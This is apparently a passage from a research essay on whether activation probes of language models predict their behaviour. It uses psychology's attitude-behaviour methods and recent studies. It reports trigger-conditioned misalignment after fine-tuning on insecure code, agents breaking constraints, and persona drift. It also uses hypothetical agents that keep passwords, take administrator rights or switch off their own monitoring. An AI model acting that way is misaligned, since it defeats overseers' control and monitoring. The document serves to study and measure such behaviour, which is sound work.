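The choice of system prompt can hide a learned change as thoroughly as reasoning did in Kaplan's study. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned on standard questions. When a system prompt told the models to fill in a code template, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. The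 study did not measure the models' internals, but a probe reading taken under the coding prompt could easily look like a false alarm if the behavioral test used no system prompt.

The cue can be small. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture of normal recipes and poisonous fish recipes behaved well on general questions. One of them gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

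The role a task implies also matters. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave agents two nearly identical jobs. In both, they checked experimental data against statistical thresholds and wrote a report. The agents misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. There was only one scenario of each kind, so other details may have contributed. Even so, a probe reading from the grant task would be a poor guide to behavior on the journal task, unless the reading changed between tasks as much as the behavior did.

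In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model had moved from its default assistant persona. They measured this along a direction in the model's activations, computed as the difference between the average for the default assistant and the average for the model playing many other characters. In one test, the model answered an unrelated question while playing a role and then received a harmful request. The further the model was from the assistant persona during its first answer, the more often it complied with the request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Part of the remaining variation came from the role itself, which the distance doesn't identify. For example, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

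### Tools, formats and long conversations

A new format often shifts a probe's scores, but the probe can still rank cases. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained probes to detect whether an agent needed a tool, then applied them to a different set of tool-use tasks. The probes matched the correct decision in 87.7% of cases for GPT-OSS 20B and 77.7% for Gemma 3 27B, but the cutoffs needed to be reset. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) moved a truth probe from plain text to chat-formatted text. In Llama, the probe did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 and worked only at deeper layers. Where it worked, the scores had shifted by a constant amount, so the study used differences between scores instead of the scores themselves.

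Conversation history can cause larger errors, because it can reverse a probe's reading. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual yes-or-no answers. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the non-factual answers moved to the factual side. They then added opposite-day examples to the data used to fit the direction, which should have separated factuality from whatever answer the conversation called for.

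The improved direction still reversed in conversations where the model appeared to claim consciousness or spiritual powers, but only for questions about those topics. General science questions stayed in the right order. Replaying a script written by another model had a similar effect, so the model didn't need to have written the conversation itself. Science-fiction stories clearly presented as fiction changed the readings much less.

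The model's answers changed along with the readings. After the conversation about chakras, its accuracy on questions about them fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. A reading would therefore agree with the behavior if taken at the same point in the conversation, but not if taken at the start. Self-reports also depend on the conversation. For example, the sycophancy ratings were no longer linked to behavior when the two were measured in separate conversations. But matching the history doesn't make the probe a reliable lie detector, because on these topics it would rate the model's false answers as factual at the point when the model gave them.

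### Reading the prompt, the reasoning or the answer

Even within one response, the researcher has to choose where to read the model's activations. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) groups the usual choices into three types: a fixed position, such as the last input token; a position tied to the content, such as the end of a name; and a combination of many tokens. Kaplan used a fixed position at the end of the prompt. Lu and colleagues averaged over the whole response.

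A small change in token position can affect a probe's accuracy. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) trained probes to separate short-term from long-term choices. The best probe was about 93% accurate at the last input token, which was a line break in every prompt, and 99.2% accurate at the last word of the choice.

The choice of tokens had almost no effect in Natarajan and colleagues' deception experiments, but they compared only different parts of a finished exchange. Whether a reading from the prompt can replace one from the answer is a separate question and seems to depend on the behavior. Ri and colleagues used a model's activations at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether it would finally refuse a request, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. The separation between eventual refusals and compliances weakened during the reasoning and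 recovered near the end. A reading from the middle would have looked less informative, even though the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning.

Refusal depends heavily on the request, which the model has already processed by then. The text-only comparison in that test used only the first generated token, so a classifier that reads the whole request might also do well.

When a model solves a reasoning puzzle, a probe may not be able to read the answer until the model is about to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. Their probe identified the final answer 18.2% of the time, about chance, sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion. The rate rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

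A probe that is highly accurate just before the answer might be detecting the model's decision, or only the name it is about to write. To tell which, Han, Kim and Jeon looked at places where the model was about to mention a wrong candidate. One probe identified the upcoming name 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to identify the model's eventual answer from the same activations, succeeded 22.1% of the time, barely above chance. The opposite pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, where a different probe on general-knowledge questions read the final answer more strongly than the next mention. The models, tasks and probes all differed, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

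In a multi-turn conversation, the latest message may matter more than anything before it. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, the text of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next response was to the assistant persona. A reading from one turn can therefore be out of date by the next, even though the weights haven't changed.

### A rule for the setting and the moment

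Researchers should take the probe reading in the same setting as the behavior, with the same system prompt, tools, history and reasoning mode, and report how many tokens separate the reading from the behavior. If the model may be run with or without reasoning, they should measure both the reading and the behavior in each mode. This gives four comparisons, two within a mode and two across modes. If mismatched settings explain why probes and behavior disagree, the reading and the behavior should agree better within a mode than across modes.

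For the administrator permission, the researcher can first apply the probe at the end of the tool output before the agent's decision. If the agent reasons at that step, the researcher should take another reading at the end of the reasoning, before the agent writes the command. A probe that works only at the last token before the command may just be detecting the command the agent is about to write. If the probe also works at the end of the tool output, a monitor has time to intervene.

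If the agent has been fine-tuned, the comparison also needs a version trained on the same tasks with harmless solutions. Without that version, a higher power-seeking reading may be only an effect of fine-tuning itself.

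## Choosing single acts or a battery of acts

A probe and a test can match in setting and timing but differ in generality. For example, the probe may measure power-seeking in general while the test covers only a single administrator permission. One remedy is to replace the single act with a battery of different acts and combine them into one behavioral score, which is called *aggregation*. Ajzen and colleagues treat aggregation as a special case of compatibility, since a total over many acts is about as general as an attitude toward a whole topic.

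### Why a pattern is easier to predict than one act

Any single act has many causes. An agent may leave a permission alone because it has little tendency to seek power, because a warning appeared in the terminal, or because the first command it tried happened to work. Most of these causes change from one act to the next, so their effects tend to cancel out over many acts, while the effects of a tendency that slightly influences every act add up.

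The same disposition can also lead to different acts. Louis Thurstone, who developed an early method for measuring attitudes, pointed out in 1931 that two people may feel equally favorable toward something and act differently. For example, one churchgoer may give money while another gives time. A researcher who records only donations would conclude that the second person's attitude did not predict behavior.

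In 1974 Fishbein and Ajzen measured people's attitudes toward religion with several scales and asked which of 100 religious behaviors they performed. Scores on these scales typically predicted single behaviors poorly but correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with the total over all 100. Participants reported both their attitudes and their behavior, so a wish to appear consistent may have raised these correlations.

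In *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, Weigel and Newman (1976) measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a medium-sized town, then gave them various real opportunities to help the environment over the next eight months. Attitudes correlated with single actions at 0.29 on average and with an index of all the actions at 0.62. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval around 0.62 is wide, from about 0.40 to 0.77, but its lower end is still above the single-action average.

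Sivacek and Crano found a similar gain in 1982 with only three actions. They asked students what they thought of a proposed exam required for graduation, then recorded whether each student signed a petition against it, whether they volunteered to help the campaign, and how many hours they pledged. Attitudes correlated with each action at 0.34 to 0.43 and with a scale combining all three at 0.60. Among the third of students whom the exam would affect most, the correlation with the scale was 0.82.

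### What adding acts does to a correlation

How much a researcher gains by adding acts depends on how strongly the acts correlate with one another. Suppose a battery has k acts, each act correlates at r with the probe reading, and every pair of acts correlates at ρ. The researcher standardizes the reading and each act (rescales them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1), then sums the standardized acts.

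The covariance of the reading with the sum is then kr, because each act contributes r. The variance of the sum is k for the acts themselves plus k(k − 1)ρ for the pairs. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the two variances multiplied together, and the reading's variance is 1, so the result is kr / √(k + k(k − 1)ρ). Dividing the top and bottom by √k gives the correlation between the reading and the battery:

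r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, this approaches r/√ρ. The limit is the correlation between the reading and whatever the acts have in common, because summing many acts averages out what is specific to each one.

| Number of acts (r = 0.14 throughout) | Correlation if ρ = 0.04 | Correlation if ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| No limit | 0.70 | 0.28 |

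A probe that correlates at 0.14 with a single act explains only 2% of the variation in that act, and most researchers would call it a failure. But if the acts correlate with one another at 0.04, the same probe predicts a battery of 100 acts about as well as religious attitudes predicted Fishbein and Ajzen's total. If the acts correlate at 0.25, the probe's correlation with the battery cannot exceed 0.28, however many acts are added, because what the acts have in common is mostly something other than what the probe measures.

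That may be due to a flaw in the battery. Suppose every situation lets an agent gain power by running a command, and some versions of the agent are more cautious than others about running commands. Caution then lowers their power-seeking scores in every situation. Suppose also that 0.21 of the 0.25 comes from caution and 0.04 from power-seeking, and that the probe reading is unrelated to caution. In this case, the probe correlates at 0.70 with the tendency it is supposed to measure, but less strongly with the battery score.

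Questionnaire designers deal with this problem by including reverse-scored items. The researcher can likewise design half of the situations so that the agent gains power by acting, and the other half so that it gains power by doing nothing, for example by failing to hand back a password after the task. Caution then raises the score as often as it lowers it. The average correlation between acts falls to about 0.04, and the limit returns to 0.70.

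High agreement among the acts therefore doesn't prove that a battery is good. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 alignment behaviors, which had an average correlation of 0.54 with one another. The battery's internal consistency, a standard estimate of reliability, was 0.978. But with an average correlation of 0.54, adding acts can raise a probe's correlation by only about 36% over that with a single act, for example from 0.14 to 0.19. If the probe measures something other than what the battery measures, the battery's high consistency doesn't raise the correlation between them.

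Researchers can also use the formula to check published results. In Sivacek and Crano's study, three acts with correlations of around 0.385 reached 0.60 together. If the scale were a simple sum, the acts would have to correlate with one another at only about 0.12. That seems too low for volunteering and pledging hours, so the scale was probably not a simple sum. Other researchers are unlikely to get such a large gain from three similar acts.

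### Samples, paraphrases and situations

An evaluator can produce 100 scores by running one prompt 100 times, wording one question in 100 ways, or writing 100 different situations. Repeating one prompt measures precisely how often the model does one thing in one situation. Rewording the question also averages out the effect of wording. Only varying the situation makes the measured behavior broad enough to match a general disposition.

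The psychologist Seymour Epstein, the most persistent advocate of aggregation, mostly repeated the same measure over time. Krahe's *Personality and Social Psychology* describes one of his 1979 studies, in which participants recorded their emotions every day for a month. Pleasant emotions on the first two days correlated at 0.36, while the average for the odd days and the average for the even days correlated at 0.88.

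Averaging out daily fluctuations is enough to explain this rise. If any two days correlate at 0.36, the algebra above predicts a correlation of about 0.89 between two averages of 14 days each. So the study shows stable differences between people in how pleasant their days are, which are hard to see from a single day, but it doesn't show that people are consistent across kinds of situations. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, tested both stability and consistency. They had 42 students report their feelings when an alarm went off at two random times a day for six weeks, and compared situations such as work and recreation. Single responses were rarely very consistent, while averages tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations.

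Gifford found in 1982 that a set of different sociable acts correlated more highly with a measure of sociability than repeated observations of one such act did. Ajzen and colleagues explain why, using discrimination against the mentally ill as an example. No single behavior captures what discrimination means, however reliably a researcher measures it, so a varied set of behaviors makes the score more valid as well as more reliable.

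The difference is probably larger for language models than for people, because a model often makes the same choice every time it is given the same situation. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) ran 25 models 20 times on each of more than 2,000 dilemmas. The models mostly made the same choice in over 90% of runs, even on dilemmas that divided people about evenly.

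Suppose a model takes unneeded power 95% of the time in half of all possible situations and 5% of the time in the other half, so its overall rate is 50%. If an evaluator draws 10 situations at random and runs each 20 times, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 14 percentage points, because the result depends heavily on which 10 situations the evaluator drew. Running 200 random situations once each cuts the standard error to about 3.5 points with the same number of runs.

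Kaplan treats each question, rather than each paraphrase, as an independent observation and computes the uncertainty by resampling whole questions. An evaluator needs four times as many questions to halve the smallest change the test can reliably detect, and paraphrases of existing questions don't count toward that total.

### Building a battery

Taubenfeld and colleagues show how to build a varied battery from an existing definition of a trait. They began with questionnaires that psychologists use to measure empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness in people. Removing duplicates and filler left 260 statements. They then dropped those that couldn't become advice from an assistant, such as "I sweat when anxious", which left 161. They reworded each of these as a tendency to recommend something. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another's shoes when upset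 became a tendency to recommend that upset people do this.

For each statement, a language model wrote 16 realistic dilemmas with two possible actions, one that fits the statement and one that opposes it. In one dilemma, a flash sale for a dream trip ends in five minutes and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Three people reviewed every dilemma, and the researchers kept only the 2,357 that all three accepted. The models answered in their own words, and an AI judge matched each answer to one of the two actions. The researchers checked 100 of the judge's decisions and found no errors.

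The battery measures advice. A model that tells a user to book the trip immediately hasn't spent any money itself, so a probe trained on agents' impulsive actions would match the battery poorly. The prompt also encouraged models to commit to one option, which removes hedging as a possible behavior.

The same steps would work for the server agent. For each kind of power-seeking in the battery, such as keeping access or raising a spending limit, the researcher would write situations that differ in task, tools and system prompt. Reviewers would then confirm that the task in each situation doesn't require the extra power. They should do this without seeing any probe readings, because a researcher who drops situations after seeing which ones the probe predicts can make almost any probe look good.

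Reviewers could also rate how typical each act is of power-seeking. Buss and Craik collected similar ratings for 100 dominant acts in 1980, and Krahe reports the results. Standard dominance questionnaires correlated with single acts at about 0.10 to 0.20. With the total of the 25 most typical acts, the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.67, and they fell steadily for groups of less typical acts. As in the religion study, people reported their own past behavior, which may have raised the figures, but it is less clear that memory or self-flattery explains why typical acts were so much easier to predict than untypical ones.

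Even a good battery may correlate only weakly with another measure of the same trait. Taubenfeld and colleagues also asked the 25 models how far they agreed with the statements, then averaged the ratings and the behavior for each trait. The ratings often failed to predict how the models ranked in behavior, even though the researchers had derived the situations from the same statements. All the models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most chose the impulsive option more than half the time.

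The second finding is less serious than it seems, because the comparison used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, and the impulsive option may be quite sensible in such dilemmas. The failure to predict rankings is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on where the midpoint lies.

### Responses, prompts, checkpoints or models

A correlation or an AUC may compare responses, prompts, checkpoints or whole models, and changing the unit can change the answer completely.

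The made-up figures below describe three models that each had ten chances to take an unneeded permission. For simplicity, all responses in a cell have the same reading.

| Model | Times it took the permission | First probe, when it did | First probe, when it didn't | Second probe, when it did | Second probe, when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 2 | 2 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 5 | 5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
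| C | 8 of 10 | 8 | 8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The first probe's average readings are 2, 5 and 8, so it ranks the models perfectly. But within any one model, it gives the same reading whether or not the model takes the permission, so it would be useless for monitoring individual responses. The second probe averages exactly 5 for every model, so a customer couldn't use it to choose between them, but within each model it perfectly separates responses that take the permission from those that don't.

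Pooling hides this difference. Across all 30 responses, the first probe flags bad ones with a moderately good AUC of 0.77, but only because of differences between the models. A researcher who pools several models or checkpoints should therefore also report the AUC for each one separately.

In real data, too, the relationship within models can differ from the relationship across them. On the implicit-bias task, Kocielnik and colleagues found a strong negative slope between intentions and behavior within models (−0.63), but an essentially flat one across the 11 models (−0.03). They measured intentions with self-reports, but probes can have the same problem.

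The choice of unit also determines what makes the scores vary. *EigenBench* (2025) scored the value alignment of 25 combinations of five models and five personas, such as "utilitarian" and "corporate". The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the model for 21%. A probe that predicted these scores well might be detecting only the persona prompt. A researcher would have to compare models with the same persona to find out whether the probe detects anything about the model.

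The right unit to compare depends on how the probe will be used. A monitor that stops bad actions needs a probe that distinguishes between responses. Someone deciding which tasks need human supervision needs one that distinguishes between prompts, and a developer checking an update needs one that distinguishes between checkpoints. Choosing between models is hardest because each model has its own activations and needs its own probe, so a reading of 5 in one may not mean the same as a reading of 5 in another.

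Aggregation is possible for only some of these units. A checkpoint can be tested in 100 situations and its acts totaled, but a single response is only one act, so there is nothing to total. Aggregation also leaves fewer data points. Testing ten models in 100 situations each produces 1,000 acts but only ten totals, and with ten points a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

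### Domains that may not be one thing

Some labels may cover acts that don't belong together. *Apples and Oranges* (Ungar, 1994) argues that "the environment" is one of them, and calls it a "synthetic macrocategory". Ungar claims that attitudes toward the environment predict behavior weakly because the category is unsuited to strong links, so better methods won't help. Weigel and Newman's correlation of 0.62 between environmental attitudes and behavior is evidence against the strong form of this claim, though it comes from 44 people in one town.

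Only some labels seem to name a single disposition. In 1982 Moskowitz recorded five kinds of dominant behavior and five kinds of dependent behavior in children over eight weeks. For dominance, the total of four behaviors predicted the fifth better than any one of them did. The dependent behaviors showed little coherence even after aggregation. Seeking help and the other dependent acts may not have had a common cause.

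The evidence on language models is mixed as well. *Pressure Reveals Character* found that one common factor accounted for 60% of the variation in its 37 behaviors across models, but self-preservation seemed unrelated to that factor or even opposed to it. A sound probe for self-preservation could therefore have a zero or negative correlation with the overall score. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) instead compared altered versions of the same model. It used system prompts, examples and further training to make 73 to 89 versions of each of three base models, and found the same three groups of traits in all three models. The two studies also measured different traits, so it is unclear whether the traits or the unit of comparison explains why one found a single common factor and the other found three groups.

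Adding unrelated acts can make a good prediction worse. If a reading correlates at 0.50 with one act and at zero with nine others, and the ten acts are independent, the reading correlates with their total at only 0.16. Epstein warned in 1980 that inappropriate aggregation can reduce both reliability and validity. Monson and colleagues argued in 1982 that a set of acts often predicts well just because it is more likely to include one predictable act. In their data, adding more acts to a set that already contained such an act didn't raise the correlation.

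Their objection is a good reason to report the correlation for each act as well as for the total. But it explains Weigel and Newman's result, in which the total had a much higher correlation than the average act, only if one act was far more predictable than the rest.

### The rare act that an average hides

An accurate average can still hide the most important change. Suppose an update makes an agent always switch off its own monitoring in one situation out of 100 and changes nothing else. The average rate of misconduct rises by one percentage point. That rise would be too small to distinguish from noise in a test like Kaplan's, whose overall score did not reveal even a larger change concentrated in two dimensions.

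Mischel and Peake raised a related objection to Epstein in the 1980s, arguing that averaging over situations erases how a person's behavior varies between them, which may be the most informative thing about the person. Other researchers reanalyzed their data and found more consistency, but an average still hides whatever variation there is. A language model's behavior may vary because of a trigger, such as the coding prompt that brought out misaligned answers in Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o model. If 5% of a battery's situations used that prompt, the model's 25% misalignment rate in those situations would raise the average by only about one percentage point.

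Rare, dangerous acts justify running the same situation many times. If an agent disables monitoring in 1% of runs, an evaluator who does 20 runs has an 82% chance of never seeing it, and needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It makes sense to run a few dangerous situations many times and the rest of the battery only once or twice.

### When to aggregate

Researchers should combine acts into a single score when the claim concerns a broad tendency, they trained the probe on an equally broad range of examples, and each unit they compare can perform many acts. They should choose the acts before looking at the readings and check that the acts correlate positively with one another, though even a correlation of 0.04 is enough if the battery is long. If the acts form separate groups, each group should get its own score.

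Researchers should use a single act when that act is what they need to predict. A monitor that has to stop an agent from taking administrator rights needs a probe narrowed to that act and tested on single episodes, not one that predicts the agent's average over 100 situations. A developer who wants to know whether an update made the agent more power-seeking should use the battery, compute one total for each checkpoint, and separately report any act that would be unacceptable even once.

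## Separating a high threshold from a weak disposition

An agent that never takes an unneeded permission may have almost no tendency to seek power, or it may have a moderate tendency that is too weak to produce this act. An act's *threshold* is the level that an internal quantity must pass before the model performs the act. Both agents score zero on a behavioral test, but a sound probe gives them different readings, so a high threshold can make a good probe look bad.

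### Refusing by letter and refusing in person

The psychologist Donald Campbell made this argument in 1963 about LaPiere's hotels, which served a Chinese couple but later refused Chinese guests by letter. As Ajzen and colleagues describe it, both responses depend on the same prejudice, but refusing a group by letter is easier than refusing two people in person. A strongly prejudiced owner does both, a moderately prejudiced owner refuses only by letter, and an unprejudiced owner never refuses. Campbell called this *pseudo-inconsistency*, because a single level of prejudice explains both responses.

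If Campbell is right, hardly anyone will refuse in person but accept by letter. Similarly, people fail to do what they intended more often than they do what they didn't intend, but this pattern would also appear if people were simply too optimistic about themselves.

A better test of Campbell's idea is to measure the attitudes of people who act inconsistently, which should be moderate if he is right. In 2004, Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal asked participants to contribute to a scholarship fund, once hypothetically and once with real money. Some agreed only when the question was hypothetical, yet their attitudes toward contributing were no less favorable than those of participants who agreed both times. Sheeran found something similar in data on exercise. Ajzen and colleagues conclude that "the jury is still out" on Campbell's idea, and that it can't explain every case where people don't do what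 they said they would.

### Disposition minus difficulty

Campbell wanted to measure attitudes by ordering acts from easiest to hardest, on the assumption that anyone who performs a hard act also performs all the easier ones. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, consider this too strict because it leaves no room for measurement error. They use the Rasch model instead, which comes from ability testing and predicts only the probability of each act:

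ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

Here p is the probability that a person performs the act, θ is the strength of the person's disposition, and δ is the difficulty of the act. When θ equals δ, the person is as likely to act as not. Each one-point increase in θ multiplies the odds of acting by about 2.7.

Suppose a server agent has a power-seeking disposition of 1, and three acts have difficulties of −2, 1 and 4. Disposition minus difficulty is 3, 0 and −3, so the agent performs the acts with probabilities of about 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05. Almost always performing the first act and almost never performing the third is therefore consistent with a single disposition.

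The table adds an updated version of the agent with a disposition of 3. The last column assumes a probe that measures the disposition perfectly and an equal number of runs from each version. All the figures are made up.

| Act | Difficulty | Probability, disposition 1 | Probability, disposition 3 | Correlation between reading and act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying in a chat that it would like more access | −2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
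| Keeping a password after the task ends | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Taking administrator rights in several steps | 4 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The probe is perfect in every row, yet its correlation with behavior ranges from 0.13 to 0.41. The correlation is lowest for the easiest act because both versions nearly always perform that act. An act best distinguishes two versions when its difficulty lies between their dispositions. At a difficulty of 2, the correlation would be 0.46.

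Testing one model on a single act can't separate a high threshold from a weak disposition. A disposition of 1 and a difficulty of 4 give the same probability, 0.05, as a disposition of −2 and a difficulty of 1. Testing the model on many acts doesn't fully solve the problem, because adding the same number to the disposition and to every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The researcher has to test several models or versions on the same acts, and can then say only which has the stronger disposition and by how much.

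### How well the model fits people

*Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily* (Kaiser, Arnold and Otto, 2014) applies the model to organ donation. About 10% of people are donors in countries where donors have to opt in, compared with about 90% where non-donors have to opt out. The log odds of being a donor are −2.2 at 10% and 2.2 at 90%, so if everyone had the same disposition, the opt-out default would lower the difficulty of being a donor by 4.4 points. However, someone who remains a donor by doing nothing may never have thought about it, so being a donor may not be the same act under the two rules.

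Researchers disagree about whether difficulty weakens the link between attitudes and behavior. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* reviewed 797 studies and found that it does. Kaiser and colleagues report a correlation of 0.54 between environmental attitudes and behavior among 3,338 people, however difficult the behavior was. But this result excludes acts that fewer than 5% or more than 95% of people performed, for which the Rasch model predicts weak correlations. The disagreement may therefore be smaller than it looks.

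The model also assumes that an act is equally difficult for everyone. *The impact of personal motivation on perceived effort and performance* (Dreijerink, Handgraaf and Antonides, 2022) placed 17 environmental behaviors of 1,536 Dutch respondents on one scale, from recycling glass to installing a heat pump. More motivated respondents thought the behaviors took less effort. A strong disposition may therefore make an act feel easier, which would make disposition and difficulty harder to separate.

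Some evidence suggests that what people say and what they do reflect one disposition. In *How do we know we are measuring environmental attitude?*, Kaiser, Merten and Wetzel compared 50 reports of past environmental behavior with 48 statements of opinion, expectation and intention. Scores on the two sets correlated at 0.65, or 0.83 after correction for noise. But the 787 respondents reported their own behavior in the same questionnaire, which could have raised both correlations.

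Critics have called Campbell's approach circular because it infers an attitude from acts and then uses the attitude to explain the same acts. Kaiser and Wilson answer that a researcher can measure the disposition with some acts and use it to predict others. They used 44 opinions and feelings about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale to predict how people said they had voted in the 1984 US election, which raised the share of correct predictions from 58% to 87%. This avoids the circularity, but the success is hardly surprising because liking a candidate is so close to voting for one. The same objection applies to probe researchers if they train a probe on certain acts and then use it to explain those acts.

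### The model that always answered YES

The clearest example of a threshold hiding information in a language model comes from Villuri and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-0.6B. The model answered YES to every logic question, although a probe could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones (AUC 0.96). Its activations seem to contain much more information about validity than its answers reveal. Villuri and colleagues examined a step between the activations and the answer to find out where that information was lost.

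A language model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token. The *margin* is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. If the model has to choose between these two words, it picks YES when the margin is above zero and NO when it is below. The margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.89, without any probe or training, so most of the information about validity had reached the model's output scores.

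Valid conclusions tended to get higher margins than invalid ones, but the answers didn't show this difference. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero and every margin was positive, so every answer was YES.

Subtracting the same number from every margin mostly fixes this, and the best number was about 2.93. For example, if a valid conclusion had a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one had a margin of 2.5, the model would answer YES to both. After the subtraction, the margins would be 0.47 and −0.43, which produce YES and NO. On logical structures that Villuri and colleagues had not used to choose the number, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Subtracting the median margin worked just as well and didn't require knowing the correct answers, only that half of the conclusions were valid.

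Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and accuracy rose to 82%, while the margin's AUC barely changed (0.880 to 0.893). Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90%. Since moving the threshold gave only 81%, the reasoning probably improved the model's judgment as well.

The probe's AUC of 0.96 overstates how well the model checks logic, because some invalid conclusions look implausible on their own. A probe reached 0.82 when the model saw only the conclusion. When the invalid conclusions used the same words with the roles swapped, the AUC was 0.59 from the conclusion alone and 0.92 with the premises, so the activations do contain information about validity.

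### The same questions under 90 prompts

Villuri and colleagues then varied the prompt for five models from three families. They combined three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options, which gave 120 configurations across the five models. In the 90 configurations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the offset grew (Spearman correlation −0.93). Accuracy was at chance beyond an offset of about two standard deviations.

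Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because accuracy must be 50% when all the margins are on the same side of zero. But each model's accuracy also varied two to eight times as much across prompts as its margin AUC did, so changing the prompt mostly moved the threshold and had little effect on the ranking. For Qwen3-4B, correcting the offset cut the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts from 10.7 percentage points to 2.2. The correction has to be refitted for each prompt, because an offset that worked for one often worked poorly for another.

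The remaining 30 configurations used arbitrary labels, such as "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03. It ranked almost every pair backwards, which moving the threshold cannot fix.

### Telling three failures apart

When behavior is at chance, the AUCs of the probe and the margin help to show why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases.

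| Case | Probe AUC | Margin AUC | What would recover the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | Shifting the margin by one number |
| Output direction misses the information | High | Near 0.5 | Reading the activations |
| Information absent | Low | Low | Neither |

The 0.6B model failed on the logic questions mostly because its threshold was wrong. The probe's AUC was 0.076 above the margin's, so the output direction also missed a little of the information. This gap shrank to 0.010 in the 4B model and 0.008 in the 8B model.

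To test the case where the information is absent, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. Every wrong position was the correct end of some other route, so the position alone didn't reveal the answer. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. For routes of four to six moves, the probe's AUC was 0.58 and the margin's was 0.54, so neither recovered much, though a low AUC from a linear probe is only weak evidence that information is absent. For routes of two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.70 and 0.59, which suggests that the model had computed part of the answer and that some of this didn't reach the output.

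Some failures, such as the reversed labels, fit none of the three cases. The 8B model provides another example. Its accuracy was 84.8% when it answered freely and 94.3% when it had to choose between YES and NO. It wrote neither word in 113 of its 1,200 free answers. An evaluator who looked only at the 84.8% might have concluded that the 8B model was worse at logic than the 4B model, which scored 93.2%.

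A low AUC for an output score also means little if the score and the probe measure different things. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave four small models arithmetic problems in which they had replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. Probes detected the altered problems with an AUC above 0.98, while six measures of the models' uncertainty about their next words stayed below 0.70. This gap is weak evidence that the output direction misses the information, because a model can be quite certain how to continue from a wrong number whether or not it has noticed the error. It would be fairer to ask the model whether the earlier step was correct and compare the probe with the YES–NO margin.

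The same probes predicted whether the error would spoil the final answer no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.53. Shifting the threshold wouldn't help, because the probes don't rank failures above recoveries. Detecting an error in the prompt is a different task from predicting a failure. The evidence on failures is also limited, because only problems the models solved in unaltered form could count as spoiled, and without extended reasoning they solved just 23% to 31% of them.

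### What the visible answer already reveals

The logic questions allow only one of two words as an answer, so the text contains little other information. In free-form answers, Villuri and colleagues' ten text features, such as length, format and completeness, matched or beat the probes. With rough keyword-based labels, the text features had an AUC of 0.870 on new material, compared with 0.856 for the probe. With labels from two stronger AI judges, the text features reached 0.947 for the 4B model, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Adding the probe to the text features didn't improve the predictions.

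These models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so their errors were visible in the text. Before the model wrote anything, four measures of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted correctness better than any probe. The activations may still contain information that the text lacks, but a probe's high AUC alone doesn't show that they do.

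If a classifier that reads only the prompt and the visible answer does as well as a probe for deception or power-seeking, the probe may still be convenient, but nobody has shown that it detects anything that isn't already in that text.

### From knowledge to dispositions

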